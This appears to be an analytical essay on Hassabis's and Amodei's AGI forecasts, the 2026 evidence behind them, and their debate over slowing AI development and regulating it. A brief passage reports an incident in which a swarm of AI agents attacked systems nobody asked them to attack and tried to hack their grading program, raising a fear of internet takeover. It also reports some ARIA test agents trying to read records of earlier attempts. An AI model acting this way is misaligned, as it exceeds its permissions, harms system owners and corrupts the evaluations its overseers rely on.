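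A success would be hard to interpret too. In replies to a Hacker News comment by eqmvii, one user pointed out that later knowledge could leak in through misdated documents, footnotes or annotations. Another, gwern, added that people may have preserved and scanned some old papers because they turned out to be on the right track.

One way to avoid these problems is to test AI on invented physics. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (2026), puts AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules that they must discover by experiment. The agents can't find these rules in old books, although in early runs some tried to read the records of previous attempts. But someone else still sets the puzzle, and a simulation gives results much faster than a laboratory, so doing well would not answer either of Hassabis's main doubts.

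Even a perfectly run Einstein test would set a very high bar. When Kantrowitz suggested that a machine able to do all this would count as superintelligent, Hassabis replied that Einstein had managed it with a human brain. That is a fair defence of his definition, but nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test. An AI that failed could still be as good as most scientists and transform the economy.

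### The evidence from 2026

AI has become very good at solving problems that people have already posed. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how quickly a computer can multiply large grids of numbers. Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the number of steps grows as the width of the grid to the power of 9/4. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the AI had to find the right answer as well as prove it, but people had posed the question decades earlier.

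Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a result that is harder for Hassabis to dismiss, a fast algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points in a network. This problem had also been open for decades. Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified the result. Devising the main ideas for an algorithm that experts had failed to find for so long is creative by any ordinary standard. Hassabis is left with the narrower objection that AI has yet to show it can choose an important question or found a new theory. These results also come from fields where checking is quick, which is where he expected AI to advance fastest.

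He was right about consistency as well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text, which fits Hassabis's emphasis on understanding the physical world.

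The fall to 86% is less dramatic than it looks. A system that answers 97% of questions correctly, and whose mistakes are random, would get five in a row right 86% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so models probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary use. Still, an agent that works alone for days has many chances to make a mistake, and a single one can ruin the job.

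A disputed discovery in biology is the best test of AI in natural science. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Weeks later, CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that nobody yet knew what the system did, which is the kind of delay Hassabis describes.

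It is also unclear how much of the discovery was Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had a larger role in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see those conversations (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). If people did steer the agents towards this kind of enzyme, the discovery shows that AI can search very well, but not that it can decide what to look for.

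### Whether the gaps need a breakthrough

Hassabis does not rule out that scaling alone will be enough to reach AGI. At the Axios event, he said scaled-up versions of current systems "could be the entirety of the AGI system", Business Insider reported. A month later he told Kantrowitz that, if pushed, he would bet that one or two big innovations will also be needed. He is sure that large models will be at least a key component of AGI, and disagrees with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers them a dead end.

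His own experience is a reason to take the scaling view seriously. He said at Stanford that the main scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how well transformers learned language from the internet, without acting in the world. He now suspects that some of their understanding of the world comes from the people who rate a model's answers during training. If so, models gained an ability that seemed to require a body mostly from text and feedback. Within a year, reasoning also went from a general weakness to a narrower one in his lists of missing abilities, although training models to reason was arguably itself a breakthrough.

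AI may also help researchers find whatever is still missing, by testing their ideas much faster. People may have to supply those ideas, since AI can't be relied on for a breakthrough if it lacks the ability to have original ideas, and in TasteVal neither the models nor the human experts came up with a new component. A new method for continual learning is software, so a lab can try it out in days. Hassabis's argument about slow experiments therefore gives little reason to expect the missing abilities themselves to take long, except for those that depend on robots.

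He has not said that he shortened his forecast because someone solved one of these problems. In June he credited agents and their use of tools, which had become useful that year, and "several things that I thought were maybe a bit further out", adding that it was "not any one thing". In October, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), which covered the same interview, reported that he still expected AGI to differ from today's models by thinking consistently and proposing original ideas. Both abilities were on his list in January 2025. His forecast has changed much more than his list, so he probably now expects the remaining problems to be solved faster.

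## What they said to each other in Paris and Davos, and the question of slowing down

Hassabis and Amodei have discussed AGI on stage together twice, in Paris in February 2025 and at Davos on 20 January 2026. Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* moderated both conversations. She said at Davos that they had not spoken on stage together in between.

They appeared together again in June 2026, when they joined the G7 leaders in Évian, France, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI executives. According to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" in how they regulate AI, and Hassabis called for a US-led standards body. When President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House in September, TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)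 named Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, among the guests, but not Hassabis.

In Paris, Amodei predicted AGI in 2026 or 2027 and Hassabis gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade, forecasts that Minton Beddoes later put to them at Davos. Both worried about the responsibility that fell on the people building AGI. The week they spoke in Paris, Hassabis told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*) that no single group should develop AI alone, and that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part. He thought racing made AI harder to keep safe, and that rules would work only if most countries accepted them. He was not hopeful, and compared the problem to climate change. The United States and the United Kingdom had just refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI safety.

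### Jobs

At Davos, Minton Beddoes told Hassabis that AI had not yet had any discernible effect on employment. Hassabis expected that for the next five years or so, AI would do what new technologies usually do, destroying some jobs and creating others that may be better. He thought it might begin to affect internships and entry-level jobs in 2026, and he sensed that hiring was already slowing. He advised students to become extremely good at using AI tools, which might help them more than a traditional internship. But after AGI, he said, the world would be in "uncharted territory".

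Amodei stood by his warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. He accepted that labour markets adapt, as they did when farm workers moved into factories and later into offices, but he feared AI would improve too fast for the markets to keep up. He could already foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior staff, and then fewer mid-level staff.

Amodei suggested that he and Hassabis might be saying the same thing, apart from their timelines. That difference, he said, "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". This is only partly right, because AI could take over most office work before it met Hassabis's stricter definition of AGI. Hassabis's forecast of new and better jobs would then cover the same years in which Amodei expects mass job losses.

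Hassabis's later forecast also makes his view on jobs harder to maintain. The five years of normal adjustment he expected at Davos would end in early 2031, but in October he said AGI was two to three years away. If he is right, the uncharted territory would begin one to two years before that period ends.

### "I prefer your timelines"

Hassabis then said it might be good to move somewhat more slowly than even he was predicting, so that society could get this right, but that slowing down would take coordination. Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines," and said he wished they had five to ten years. If he was right and AGI could arrive in one or two, he asked, why not slow down to Hassabis's timeline?

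"Well, you could just slow down," Minton Beddoes said. Amodei answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which he said would leave a competition "between me and Demis" that he was very confident they could work out.

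Minton Beddoes pointed out that the Trump administration wanted to sell the chips to tie China to American suppliers. Amodei thought this might make sense for telecoms equipment, but he compared selling AI chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea so that Boeing, which made the casings, could profit. The comparison depends heavily on his forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. If it were ten years away, the chips on sale in 2026 would be badly out of date by then, and selling them would matter much less.

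At the end, Minton Beddoes asked what would have changed by the time the three met again. Amodei said the biggest thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis agreed, but added world models and continual learning, which he thought researchers would have to solve if self-improvement did not "deliver the goods on its own". He also thought robotics might have a breakout moment. When Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI took a little longer, Hassabis said, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world."

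### Amodei's argument against slowing down alone

Amodei's answer at Davos was brief, and it depends on an assumption he did not spell out there, that losing the race would be worse than running it too fast. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. China and other authoritarian states are building the same technology at a similar pace.
2. An agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.
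3. If American companies slowed down alone, an authoritarian state could get powerful AI first, and that would be worse than the risks of going fast.
4. So American companies cannot slow down while their foreign rivals can keep pace.
5. Without American chips, those rivals would fall behind, and the American companies could then agree among themselves to slow down.

In this argument, slowing down is all or nothing. But a country with a lead can give up part of it and still be ahead, so the size of the lead matters. Ten months later, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With a lead of that size, the threat from China would rule out a delay of several years but not one of several weeks.

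In the same passage he said the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone therefore risks losing its place to an American competitor before a Chinese one catches up. At Davos he had treated competition between American companies as the part of the problem they could easily solve.

Events in 2026 mostly support his doubts about an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline does not limit how fast anyone builds AI. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for closer cooperation, despite progress at a summit with President Xi.

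### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis had said at Davos that slowing down would require coordination. In July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

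Hassabis told Axios he wanted a U.S.-led global AI watchdog running by the end of the year. He warned that within 18 months, openly available models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

The proposal would help American companies slow down together, but it would do much less to slow Chinese labs. The body's main power would be over access to the American market, and a Chinese lab could give up that market and keep training. Testing models before release would not stop the self-improvement loop, since a company can use a new model for its own research without releasing it. The essay also includes no step that Google DeepMind would take alone.

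### Amodei's change of course

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

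He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, as he had predicted at Davos. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet.

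Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

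The companies have had less success in slowing down together than Amodei's confidence at Davos suggested. He acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The White House accord that month was voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive because the accord also encouraged companies to let in outside evaluators.

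On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

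The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the effect of each measure. Lifland (2026) gives the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Status | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Anthropic is doing this | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | Anthropic is trying this | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
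| 60- to 90-day wait | Amodei proposes this as law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because research continues in the meantime and the delay happens only once, whereas a waiting period slows every round of the self-improvement loop. The estimates for the waiting periods are generous, since they assume that the leading developer follows the rule throughout the acceleration and, for the longer wait, applies it to every small improvement to a model. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued that the delay was only part of what Anthropic was giving up, because the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

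Even so, these are small steps towards what Amodei said he wanted. Moving from his Davos timeline to Hassabis's would have required a delay of at least three years, but in his September essay he wrote of gaining one or two.

Amodei became more willing to slow down first. In January he made a slowdown conditional on cutting off China's chips. By November he had delayed Anthropic's own model, though Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei was still asking for three bills on chips. His stated reasons concern the growing danger of moving fast and have little to do with progress on China. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", wants export controls, and says authoritarian states must not build AI first.

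Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of an agreement with China. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" without a pause. They therefore disagree about how hard the safety problem is as well as about China.

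### Whether the two men mostly agree

By July 2026, Axios was describing Hassabis, Amodei and Altman as having converged on regulation. All three wanted outsiders to test the most advanced models before release and the United States to take the lead. Hassabis and Amodei still disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model. Hassabis preferred to start with voluntary testing by an industry-funded body. Jack Clark, Amodei's co-founder, nevertheless called Hassabis's framework "excellent".

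Amodei played down their differences at Davos, saying that they agreed AI would be incredibly powerful and that it was "just a question of exactly when". That describes their policies fairly but leaves out their disagreement about how AGI will come about. Hassabis could support all of Amodei's proposals and still think that the self-improvement loop will stall without continual learning or a better world model.

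### Whether their interests colour their forecasts

Amodei is more exposed to the charge of self-interest, because investors in Anthropic are betting directly on AI. Quartz wrote that his January essay on AI's dangers "also reads as a positioning statement". In June, as Anthropic and OpenAI both prepared to sell shares to the public, *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the governance scrutiny the two companies faced.

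Slowing down need not hurt a company's standing with investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period, according to a Reuters report relayed by Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of why investors bought, but it gives no sign that caution had lost the company their support.

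Evidence from outside Anthropic increasingly supports Amodei's forecast, which makes it harder to dismiss as a sales pitch, though it doesn't prove the forecast right. METR, which does not sell AI models, found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Hassabis, who depends less on investors than Amodei does, has brought his own date much closer to Amodei's.

Anthropic's reputation for caution also helps it recruit. Amodei says many employees joined because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. He argues that this pushes competitors to adopt the same practices, which he calls a "race to the top", and that it works best when Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that by trying to lead, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and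 that a company can influence others from second place. Recruitment explains his emphasis on safety better than it explains his early dates for AGI, although urgency may attract some people too.

Both men also want policies that could benefit their companies. The case for chip controls is stronger if powerful AI will arrive soon, and those controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Brookings, which receives money from Google, called Hassabis's proposal at the G7 "obviously self-serving". Axios reported fears that strict rules would entrench the largest companies, because they can best afford the lawyers and security staff needed to comply.

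Hassabis's answer is to exempt any model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. That would protect most small developers, but not one that builds a frontier model. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, neither of which would reduce the legal burden on Anthropic. Brookings thought governments should accept the standards proposal despite the self-interest behind it, as long as they and civil society had a say in the standards and could enforce them.
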